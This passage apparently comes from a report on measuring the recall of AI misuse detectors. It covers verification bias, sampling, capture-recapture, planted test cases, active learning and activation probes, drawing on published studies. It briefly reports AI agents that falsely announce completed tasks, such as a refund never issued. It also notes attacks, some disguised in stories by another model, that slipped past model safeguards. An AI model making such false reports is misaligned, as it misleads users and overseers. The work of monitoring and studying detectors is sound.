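Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Doctors often order a biopsy only after an abnormal screening result, so they rarely learn which patients with normal results are ill. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients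 who had a biopsy, imaging caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

That figure is far too high, because the 40 patients represent 400. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 patients with abnormal images have cancer, about 67 of all 100 do, and if 5 of 40 patients with normal images have cancer, about 50 of all 400 do. Imaging therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a corrected recall of 57%.

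The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, doctors in effect choose at random whom to check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the data cannot test this assumption, because it concerns information nobody recorded. The paper also explains that if the test result alone determines who gets checked, precision (the share of positive results that are correct) is unbiased, but uncorrected recall is biased.

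Cronin and Vickers found that the correction also becomes very unstable when the checks find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would have risen to 87%, and if they had found none, to 100%. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected recall of 100%, but a single missed case would have cut that to 70%.

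### When a system looks where it has already found something

If a company uses its confirmed cases to decide where to look next, the initial error can grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a simple model of police patrols. In the model, a city has two areas and one officer. Each day the city sends the officer to one area, chosen with probability proportional to the crimes on record there. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, and the city adds any discovery to that area's record.

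If both areas have the same crime rate, each area's share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, so the city never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, using police records and estimates of drug use. One district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation sent it all of them.

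Residents' crime reports weaken the effect because they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the 11% area 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. An AI company has less of this protection because few people can report a private conversation with a chatbot.

The remedy is to weight each discovery in inverse proportion to the chance that an officer was there to make it. A crime discovered in an area with 90% of patrols counts one-ninth as much as one discovered in an area with 10%. The records then converge to the true ratio of crime rates, provided officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go.

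The weights work only if every area has some chance of a visit. When a detector uses a fixed threshold, conversations that score below the threshold have no chance of review, and no weight can correct for that. Any estimate of recall therefore needs some information from outside the queue.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest source of such information is a random sample of the traffic that never reached reviewers. Tests of AI systems that check other AI systems' answers need such samples too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) could calculate a checker's recall only for questions the checker had flagged at least once, so experts separately examined claims that it had accepted.

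When misuse is rare, the sample has to be very large. In the example with 100 million conversations, the 145 misses are spread over 99,997,145 unflagged conversations, or about one in 690,000. A random sample of 10,000 would take 500 hours to read and would have a 98.6% chance of containing no misuse.

A random sample that contains no misses still sets an upper limit on how common they are. By the *rule of three*, if *n* random checks find nothing, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. (If the rate were exactly 3/*n*, the chance of finding nothing would be about 5%.) Here the limit is 3 in 10,000, so there could be up to about 30,000 misses a day. The sample is consistent with any recall from 3% to 100%.

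Begg and Greenes's correction gives a single figure instead of a range, but that figure would be badly misleading here. If the 10,000 checks found no misuse, the corrected recall would be 100%. If they found one case, that case would stand for 10,000 others and the corrected recall would be 8%. The true value is 85.5%, and no audit result would produce an estimate near it.

Reviewers would have to read about 690,000 conversations to expect to find one miss. This would take 34,500 hours, and they would still have a 37% chance of finding none. A team that read 1,000 a day would need almost two years, by which time both the detectors and the misuse would have changed. Rarer misuse requires more labels, because the number needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the same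 point about testing AI models for rare failures.

### Sampling by layer

A company can do better by sampling most heavily where it expects to find misses. The judge dismissed 98,094 conversations that the classifier had flagged, and these contain 95 of the 145 misses. Reading a random 10,000 of them takes the same 500 hours and should turn up about ten misses. Each represents 9.8 misses in the full group, so finding ten gives a usable estimate of the judge's mistakes, at 98 misses with a 95% interval from about 47 to 180.

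The other 50 misses are hidden among nearly 100 million conversations that the classifier never flagged. Its scores may help to find them. Suppose that 40 of the 50 are in the million conversations just below the threshold, and that reviewers take samples from three layers:

| Layer | Conversations | Misses | Sample size | Expected finds | Conversations each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
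| Dismissed by the judge | 98,094 | 95 | 10,000 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Just below the classifier's threshold | 1,000,000 | 40 | 50,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Everything else | 98,899,051 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 9,890 |

To estimate the total, the company multiplies the number of misuse cases found in each layer by the number in the last column and adds up the results. If reviewers find ten, two and zero cases, the estimate is 98 + 40 + 0 = 138, close to the true 145. But the upper limit for the last layer is almost 30,000. The estimate is close only because the classifier gave nearly all misuse a fairly high score, which the sample can't confirm. A new kind of misuse that scored near zero would fall in the last layer, and the audit would almost certainly miss it.

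Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each post's chance of entering the daily sample is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every viewed post some chance of selection, however low its score. When estimating the total, the system divides each post's contribution by its chance of selection, so favoring high-scoring posts doesn't bias the estimate. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

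Bad risk scores make such an estimate less precise but do not bias it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severely degraded scores widened the confidence interval by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3%. Relying too heavily on the scores also reduces precision. Raising them to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged, because a few cases that were unlikely to be sampled then carried very large weights.

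Labelling mistakes are a more serious threat. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless posts, about half of the posts marked as violations are harmless. The reviewers from the previous section recognise 90% of misuse and wrongly confirm 5% of harmless conversations. Among 10,000 conversations that the judge dismissed, they would confirm about 9 real cases and 500 harmless ones. Scaling this up to all dismissed conversations gives an estimate of about 5,000 misses, when the true number is 95.

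If the labeller's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* are known, a standard correction gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

It would not fix this audit, because chance alone moves the number of false confirmations up or down by about 22, more than twice the number of real cases. The company would need several careful reviews of each apparent case of misuse.

At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labelling and people check a random sample of its work. An AI company could likewise have a model read far more unflagged traffic than people can. But if the judge from the 100-million example read 10 million random conversations that the classifier had not flagged, it would send reviewers four or five real cases along with about 200,000 false alarms, which is again too many for them to read.

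A different problem arises if people label the flagged cases and a model labels the rest, because the labels then come from two different standards. De Groot and colleagues describe this problem in a study of a test for elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray, while most of the others got only a telephone follow-up, which can miss fractures that an X-ray would show. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each standard.

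Adjusting for a model's average error rate does not always correct distorted results. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label online conversations, found that this adjustment failed because the errors followed patterns in the conversations. The researchers recommend using the model to choose what people label and basing conclusions on the human labels.

### An audit of real chatbot conversations

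*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used several of these methods on 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. The researchers looked for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, not misuse, but detectors for either can miss cases in the same way.

A language model judged each conversation four times. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had not. They confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, though in 77 of them the chatbot had still pointed the user to crisis services.

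The researchers also checked 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of four runs, below its usual threshold of three. They found none in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among such conversations is about 0.94%.

None of this covered conversations the judge had not flagged, so clinicians also read 600 random conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six contained signs of risk, and the judge had flagged all six. Its measured recall was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

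This audit had the advantage of a high base rate, since about 1% of Ash conversations contained what the clinicians were looking for. At the base rate in the 100-million example, a random sample of 600 conversations would have a 99.4% chance of containing no misuse.

### Comparing two detectors

*Capture–recapture* estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first used it in the 1890s to count plaice in a Danish fjord. Suppose a biologist marks and releases 100 fish, then later catches another 100 and finds that 10 have marks. Marked fish make up about a tenth of the population, so there are about 1,000 fish. In general, with n₁ and n₂ cases on the two lists and m on both:

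estimated total = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose the company runs a second detector on all traffic and it catches 600 of the 1,000 real cases. If its misses are unrelated to the classifier's, it catches 60% of the 950 real cases the classifier caught, which is 570. The company can then estimate the total by multiplying the two detectors' counts and dividing by the overlap: 950 × 600 / 570 = 1,000. This is correct and doesn't require knowing either detector's recall. However, reviewers must first remove the false alarms from both lists, which is a large job when fewer than one flag in a hundred is real.

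The classifier and judge in the cascade cannot serve as the two detectors, because the judge receives only what the classifier flagged. Everything the judge catches is therefore also on the classifier's list, and the formula gives 950 × 855 / 855 = 950, the number the classifier caught.

The method also requires the two lists to be independent and every case to have the same chance of appearing on a given list, according to *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the method to count infections. Both conditions are doubtful for misuse. Suppose the second detector still catches 600 cases, but only 5 of the 50 that the classifier misses. The overlap is then 595, and the estimated total falls to 958. The company would conclude that its classifier misses 8 cases a day when it misses 50.

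The estimated total is also too low when some cases are harder to detect than others, even if the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are blatant and half are subtle, and each detector independently catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Each catches 500 cases, with 410 on both lists, so the estimate is 500 × 500 / 410, or about 610. The overlap consists almost entirely of blatant cases, which makes both detectors look better than they are.

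Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are especially correlated among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Buying the second detector from another company may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

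Using detectors that work differently seems more promising. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines two detectors of AI-written text and treats their errors as independent because one learned from labelled examples and the other measures how predictable the text is. This assumption is plausible but may not hold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge tended to err in the same places.

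Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true count was known. The aim was to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and Theodoro interrupted the logging on purpose. Two logs that failed in the same outages gave estimates that were on average 54 actions too low, and the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Theodoro then compared the two logs together with a record of the system's final state, which had gaps for other reasons. This time the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Another 23 runs failed technical checks.)

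The results did not show when the estimates were wrong. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final-state record could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. For AI misuse, the closest equivalent to the final-state record would be evidence that does not come from detectors, such as user reports or police investigations. Such evidence is scarce and probably over-represents misuse that has already caused visible harm.

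### Planting known cases

A company can also create examples of misuse, send them through its own system and count how many reach a reviewer. If 171 of 200 planted cases do, the estimated recall is 85.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 90%. The base rate doesn't affect this calculation, so 200 planted cases give a narrower interval than a random sample of several million conversations. Nobody has to read customers' unflagged conversations, and the company can see whether the classifier or the judge missed each case that didn't reach a reviewer.

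Together with the 855 confirmed cases in the queue, this result suggests that the system misses between about 95 and 210 real cases a day. This estimate is far more informative than the limit of 30,000 from the random sample, but it depends on real misuse being as easy to detect as the planted cases.

Software researchers have used planted cases to measure what inspections miss. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues, in which professionals inspected four requirements documents. The researchers had reinserted 15 to 29 known defects in each document, so they knew the true total. Most were real defects that people had made while writing the documents or had found later in development.

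An AI company has no comparable record of real misuse, because its confirmed cases are mostly ones that its detectors caught. If it tests the system by planting copies of those cases, selective labels distort the test too. Suppose 80% of misuse is of familiar kinds and the rest is new, and that the system catches 95% of the familiar misuse and 10% of the new. A test using only familiar kinds would show 95% recall, but the true figure is 78%. Specialists can invent new kinds of misuse for the test, but they can't know how common each kind is in real traffic, so they don't know how much weight to give it. Misuse that shows up only across many conversations is harder to plant, because the company also has to fabricate a believable account history.

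## Studies of detectors trained and tuned on reviewed cases

A company can use its reviewers' verdicts to improve the detector as well as to measure it. It can retrain the detector on the reviewed cases, reweight the scores, or rewrite the instructions of a language model that acts as judge. Researchers have published studies of each method, but most of these studies measure success on selected cases, so selective labels can distort the results as well as the training.

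### Choosing which cases people label

In active learning, the current detector scores new traffic, a selection rule picks some of the cases, and people label them. The company then retrains the detector, tests it on separate data, and starts again. The test data should include a random sample of traffic, not just flagged cases.

The selection rule determines which mistakes the new labels can correct.

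| Cases people label | Mistakes the labels can correct | Mistakes they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain (scores near 0.5) | Close calls in both directions | Confident mistakes |
| High-scoring | False alarms, including confident ones | Misses |
| Unusual (unlike earlier labelled cases) | Misses of new kinds of misuse, even at low scores | Misses that look like ordinary traffic |
| Random | Any mistake common enough to turn up | Rare mistakes |

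Uncertain cases contain far more misuse than random ones, but only once the detector has learned roughly what misuse looks like. *PromptAL* (2025) points out that models trained on very few examples estimate probabilities badly, which makes their uncertainty scores unreliable. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, sensibly began with 50 to 100 varied examples per language and selected for uncertainty only from the second round.

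Other projects also combine rules for selecting cases. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) sends people the cases in which a model has low confidence or changes its answer when the prompt is reworded. *SeRe* (2026), a dataset of security-related code reviews, adds every case that all its models classify as positive, because positives are scarce. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a scheme that favours texts a model has probably mislabelled but includes 10% random sampling. Such a small random share is a weak safeguard when misuse is rare.

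### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) is an early published account of active learning at an AI company. In it, Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe how they built OpenAI's classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

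The team first drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored it with the latest classifier. It then ran three selection methods in parallel. One picked cases at random, one picked from those above a score threshold, and one picked those with scores closest to 0.5. The team then grouped the selected cases using data attached to each one and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group with 10,000 cases counted ten times as much as a group with 100, instead of a hundred times.

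To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 pieces of traffic, chose about 2,000 for labelling and retrained the detector. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with random selection. About 40% of the cases chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gain ranged from 10-fold to 22-fold across categories. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67% with active learning and 0.03% with random selection, or about 13 examples per 2,000 labels instead of fewer than one.

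The classifier also improved more in every category than it did with random selection. The size of that improvement is less certain for the rarest categories, because the test set had about 5,500 pieces of traffic and, if it was a random sample, contained only one or two hateful threats. The experiment tested the three methods together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Markov and colleagues did not try selecting for variety directly because of the computation required. A new kind of misuse that scored near zero could therefore enter the training data only through the random share.

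Active learning left some problems in the training data. Earlier versions of the classifier marked the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples that paired insults with groups of people and with random objects, so that the classifier would learn that neither a group's name nor an insult was enough by itself to make a text hateful. The team also used a language model to write examples for categories that were still rare after several rounds of labelling.

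*Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) describes a later version of OpenAI's classifier that covers more categories and accepts images. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small "steerable" language model that labels content according to an adjustable policy.

### Recalibrating scores at Meta

Large platforms run many detectors whose scores are not comparable. A 0.9 from a nudity detector may mean something different from a 0.9 from a hate-speech detector, and both meanings change as users find ways around the detectors. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta used reviewers' verdicts to put such scores on one scale.

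Meta's method divides each detector's scores into ranges and uses past reviews to estimate how severe the violations in each range are. It rescales the scores using these estimates, gives each post the highest of its rescaled scores, and combines that with the post's predicted views to set the review order. New verdicts update the estimates every five minutes, and older verdicts count for less.

Meta learns a post's true severity only if someone reviews it, so the method also has to send reviewers some posts whose severity is uncertain. It is a *bandit* algorithm, a type that balances choosing options with high estimates against testing options with little data. Suppose reviews suggest that a top score from an established detector corresponds to a severity of 3, give or take 0.2. For a new detector, the estimate is 2, give or take 2. The algorithm compares the upper ends, 3.2 and 4, and sends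 the new detector's cases to reviewers first. If most of those cases are harmless, the estimate and its margin both shrink, and the new detector loses its priority.

Meta can add a detector quickly because its algorithm can learn from reviews how useful the detector is. For example, after a wave of racist emojis aimed at black footballers, staff wrote a simple detector for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football.

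In August 2021, Meta compared the method with its previous system in a live test of more than two million reviews. The new method raised the total value of reviewed content, measured by severity and predicted views, by 13%. To match that, the old system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, or about an hour a week for each of Meta's 15,000 reviewers. The 13% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 25.2%. The measure counts only content that reached reviewers, so it cannot be used to tell whether the method missed less misuse overall.

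Lykouris and Weng later criticised this kind of exploration as short-sighted because it accounts for how valuable a review might be for the current post but not for how the label would improve later decisions. They therefore added a separate queue for informative labels. Researchers have also widened the range of decisions such algorithms make. The algorithm in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) chooses between removing a post automatically and asking for a review. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) adjusts a platform's whole mix of interventions in response to their effects. Its method had the lowest overall losses in two simulated scenarios, but a simulation cannot show how real users would react.

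### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

If the detector is a language model, a company can improve it without retraining. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did so after false alarms had overwhelmed its analysts. Its 21 "evaluators" are language models that run after a conversation and check the AI's replies for faults, such as ignoring a student's distress or stating something false. They flag these faults whether or not the user misused the tool, and analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags from a six-month period and could not confirm 94% of them.

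MagicSchool changed three things:

- For most evaluators, the judge now examines a reply several times, up to five, and flags it only if every run finds a fault. The first favourable verdict ends the process, which keeps costs low.
- The team chose the best judge model for each evaluator separately.
- The instructions became less strict. The evaluator for excessive praise used to react to three praising phrases in a short passage. It now requires at least five, and the praise must clearly displace the teaching.

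The team ran the old and new evaluators on replies to 2,482 synthetic requests. Flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

The reduction is large enough that analysts almost certainly have less to read, but the precision figures are weaker evidence. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so results on new cases could be worse. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. The new evaluators produced 19 more correct flags on the same replies, so either the old evaluators had missed some of these faults or the check of their flags had wrongly dismissed some correct ones.

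Precision also varied widely between evaluators. Thirty of the 43 correct flags concerned replies that were cut off or badly formatted. Another 20 flags concerned incomplete answers, which the paper describes as false alarms in the text but as real faults in a table caption. The text is probably right, because 20 more real faults would bring the total to at least 50, more than the 43 correct flags. About half of the ten flags for mathematical errors were correct. By subtraction, about 8 of the remaining 28 flags were correct, a precision of about 29% for the other 17 evaluators combined, including student safety, which had six flags.

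### What a small set of severe cases can show

An evaluator can reach high precision by flagging almost nothing. To guard against this, Rohlfs and colleagues built a second set of 570 synthetic cases, each with an obvious and severe fault. In one, a student writes in the middle of an essay that they want to hurt themselves, and the AI comments only on the essay. The new evaluators caught all 570. Before the changes, individual evaluators had caught between 73% and 100% of their own cases.

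The set contains only 12 to 79 cases per evaluator. Catching all 12 cases in the smallest group gives a 95% lower bound of 73.5% on the catch rate, so the evaluator could still miss a quarter of such faults. An evaluator that misses one fault in ten would catch all 12 cases 28% of the time. With 79 cases, the lower bound is 95.4%. An evaluator that misses one in ten would almost certainly miss at least one of the 79, but one that misses one in fifty would still catch them all 20% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that an evaluator misses less than 1% of faults would take about 300 cases without a miss.

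Even these bounds are optimistic, because the team used the same cases to choose the final versions. For example, it rejected one version of the student safety evaluator because that version accepted a reply that ignored a student's distress. MagicSchool required the evaluators for the most serious faults to catch every case before it would deploy them, so any that it deployed would have a perfect score on these cases. A fair test would need new cases that were not used to choose the versions.

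A larger set of the same kind would still leave out subtle faults, because reviewers dropped borderline cases. The team says it also dropped cases on which people and judge models disagreed, though apparently not for student safety and discrimination. These omissions matter because the rule that every run must agree affects subtle cases most. If each run has a 99% chance of catching an obvious fault, three independent runs all catch it 97% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of catching a subtler fault, all three catch it only 51% of the time, and all five of five runs catch it only 33% of the time. Runs of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so the real loss should be smaller, but the 570 cases cannot measure it.

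Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They treat the set as a check that obvious failures still raise a flag, and say that the unanimity rule would not suit front-line moderation. Replies on which the runs disagree go into a lower-priority record. An AI company that adopted the method for misuse could have reviewers read a sample of that record to estimate how much misuse the rule misses.

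### Equal scores, unequal workloads

Researchers often summarise a detector in one number. A common choice is the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two studies from 2026, neither about chatbot misuse, show that such a number may not reflect how much work a detector creates. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on simulated records from one company where a few employees leaked or stole data. Each model first read all the records and escalated suspicious employees, then investigated those employees in detail and gave a verdict on each.

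DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both got an F1 score of 0.80 for their verdicts. Each identified the two guilty employees counted in the test but also wrongly accused a phone scam victim, so precision was 67% and recall was 100%. But DeepSeek had escalated 3 people for investigation, and Llama had escalated 41. If people carried out the investigations, Llama would create almost fourteen times as much work for the same result.

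The F1 score for the first step does show the difference between the models, at 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama, so the problem is using the final score to judge a process with several steps. The study illustrates this well, but it simulated only one company with two guilty employees, which is too few to rank the models reliably.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies AI agents that say they have completed a task when they have not, such as by announcing a refund they never issued. A simple detector based on counts of words and word pairs found 72% of these failures when limited to flagging 10% of cases. The best language-model judge found 13%. The judges tended to accept a task as complete when the closing message was confident, as it typically is in this kind of failure.

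The gap between 72% and 13% overstates how much better the detector was than the judge, because they were tested on different sets of cases. Only about 7% of the detector's cases were failures, so flagging 10% of cases could in principle catch them all. Almost half of the judge's cases were failures, so even a perfect judge flagging 10% could have caught only about 21% of them.

The *AUROC* gives a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common failures are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, and the best judge reached 0.64. The detector also takes about a millisecond per case, compared with the judge's four seconds. But the detector's 72% would normally go with an AUROC above 0.9, so the 72% probably comes from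 an easier test in which the same tasks appeared in training.

AUROC does not measure reviewers' workload, since it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes fixing the share of cases that moderators can review, then measuring the combined accuracy of the model and the moderators. This accounts for workload but assumes that moderators are always right.

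### Current misuse classifiers and probes

Some of the newest misuse detectors are *activation probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The table compares their selected probe with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model that classifies each request.

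| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Direct attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks another model had disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. Kramár and colleagues also tested combinations in which the probe decides clear cases and the language model judges doubtful ones. One combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. In their overall error measure, they weight a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company more worried about misses might choose differently.

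Simple probes failed on long inputs. One that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks hidden among large amounts of code, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The selected probe, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues presented a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026). They split long agent sessions into chunks, such as a single request or action, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, many of which were deliberately difficult. Kimi K3, a general language model set to a similar false-alarm limit, caught 72.7%. On a test of single requests, however, language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

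The probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. The workload example assumed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day from 100 million conversations. At 0.56%, the same conversations would produce 560,000. Alfano and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.09% of coding sessions, but recall on single harmful requests fell from 79% to 68%. These rates are for cyber misuse alone, and a company that runs detectors for several kinds of harm has to add up their false alarms.

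The probe also flagged most of the attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, reducing successful attacks that remained unflagged from 8.3% to 0.6% of all attempts. The attacker did not know about the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to evade it.

Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the existing processors reduced output speed by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

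### Disagreement and drift

Even people who follow the same rules can label a case differently. Markov and colleagues held regular meetings about borderline cases and rewrote the instructions when labellers and auditors disagreed. They also searched for wrong labels by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other half. People then checked a sample of the cases where the model disagreed with the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, they relabelled all the cases with such disagreements. This method finds labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but not mistakes that labellers make consistently.

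Language models now do much of this labelling. This spares people from reading distressing material, but the models' labels sometimes differ from human ones. When Advani checked 200 failed tasks by hand, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels in 83.5% of cases, while a simple set of text patterns agreed in 91.5%. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe entirely on labels from a language model that worked through a series of policy questions. If the model was unsure of an answer and the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk got no label and was left out of the test. The 93.1% recall therefore applies to fairly clear cases and could be much lower on ambiguous ones.

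Detectors also get worse as traffic changes. When Advani trained a detector on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7. Using 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to around 0.8. Collecting that many real examples is easy for a common failure but slow for rare misuse. Meta responds to changing traffic by giving old labels less weight, but a rare kind of violation may have few recent examples.

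Sometimes the detector changes while the traffic stays the same. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to a judge model cut the share of replies that passed the factual-accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a day. Analysts spent time investigating before they confirmed that the replies had not become worse. A company can detect this kind of change before it switches by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and comparing how many each flags.

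## Experiments on how reviewers treat flagged cases

The workload calculations assumed that reviewers recognise 90% of real misuse and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. Experiments can measure such rates because the researchers choose the cases and usually know the right answers. Researchers can also isolate causes, for example by showing a detector's verdict to some reviewers and hiding it from others. But none of the experiments below used real cases of AI misuse, and most participants worked for minutes or hours, whereas a reviewer's habits form over months.

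### Two errors and an opposite habit

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to overlook what the system does not flag. These two errors arise in different ways in a review queue.

Reviewers can easily accept a wrong flag because they see a label, such as "planned violence", and a score before judging the case themselves. A reviewer who has three minutes and finds the novelist's questions about sedatives under that label may confirm it without scrolling back to the manuscript.

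Reviewers overlook misuse when a flag draws their attention elsewhere. Suppose a user drafts messages to defraud pensioners, and no detector flags them. The next day, a detector flags the same account for a crude joke about explosives. The reviewer reads the joke, dismisses the flag and closes the case without noticing the fraud.

Both errors probably have the same cause. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to keep in mind, as reviewers with a long queue do.

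Many false alarms can produce the opposite habit, *false-alarm fatigue*. If 99 flags in 100 are wrong, a reviewer would be right 99% of the time by dismissing them all, and so may start to dismiss flags after a glance. A company that protects against one of these errors can easily make another worse.

### Effort and attitude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct AI mistakes less often if correcting them takes effort or if they have a favourable view of AI. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave US crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They showed a suggested figure with each table and asked whether this figure, "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were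 wrong.

They varied three things at random:

- Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to click "incorrect".
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 by being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of these had a wrong suggestion.

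The extra effort of typing in the right figure made participants reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

In misuse review, acting on a flag probably takes more work than dismissing it. A dismissal may take one click, while a ban or a referral needs evidence and a written reason. If the extra work discourages reviewers from acting, they will dismiss too many real cases.

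The evidence on attitudes is weaker. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But they measured it in a survey a week earlier and could not assign it at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect performance. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey.

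Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The second result suggests that a few early mistakes do not make people distrust a system, but a ten-table session is too short to rule out fatigue over a working week.

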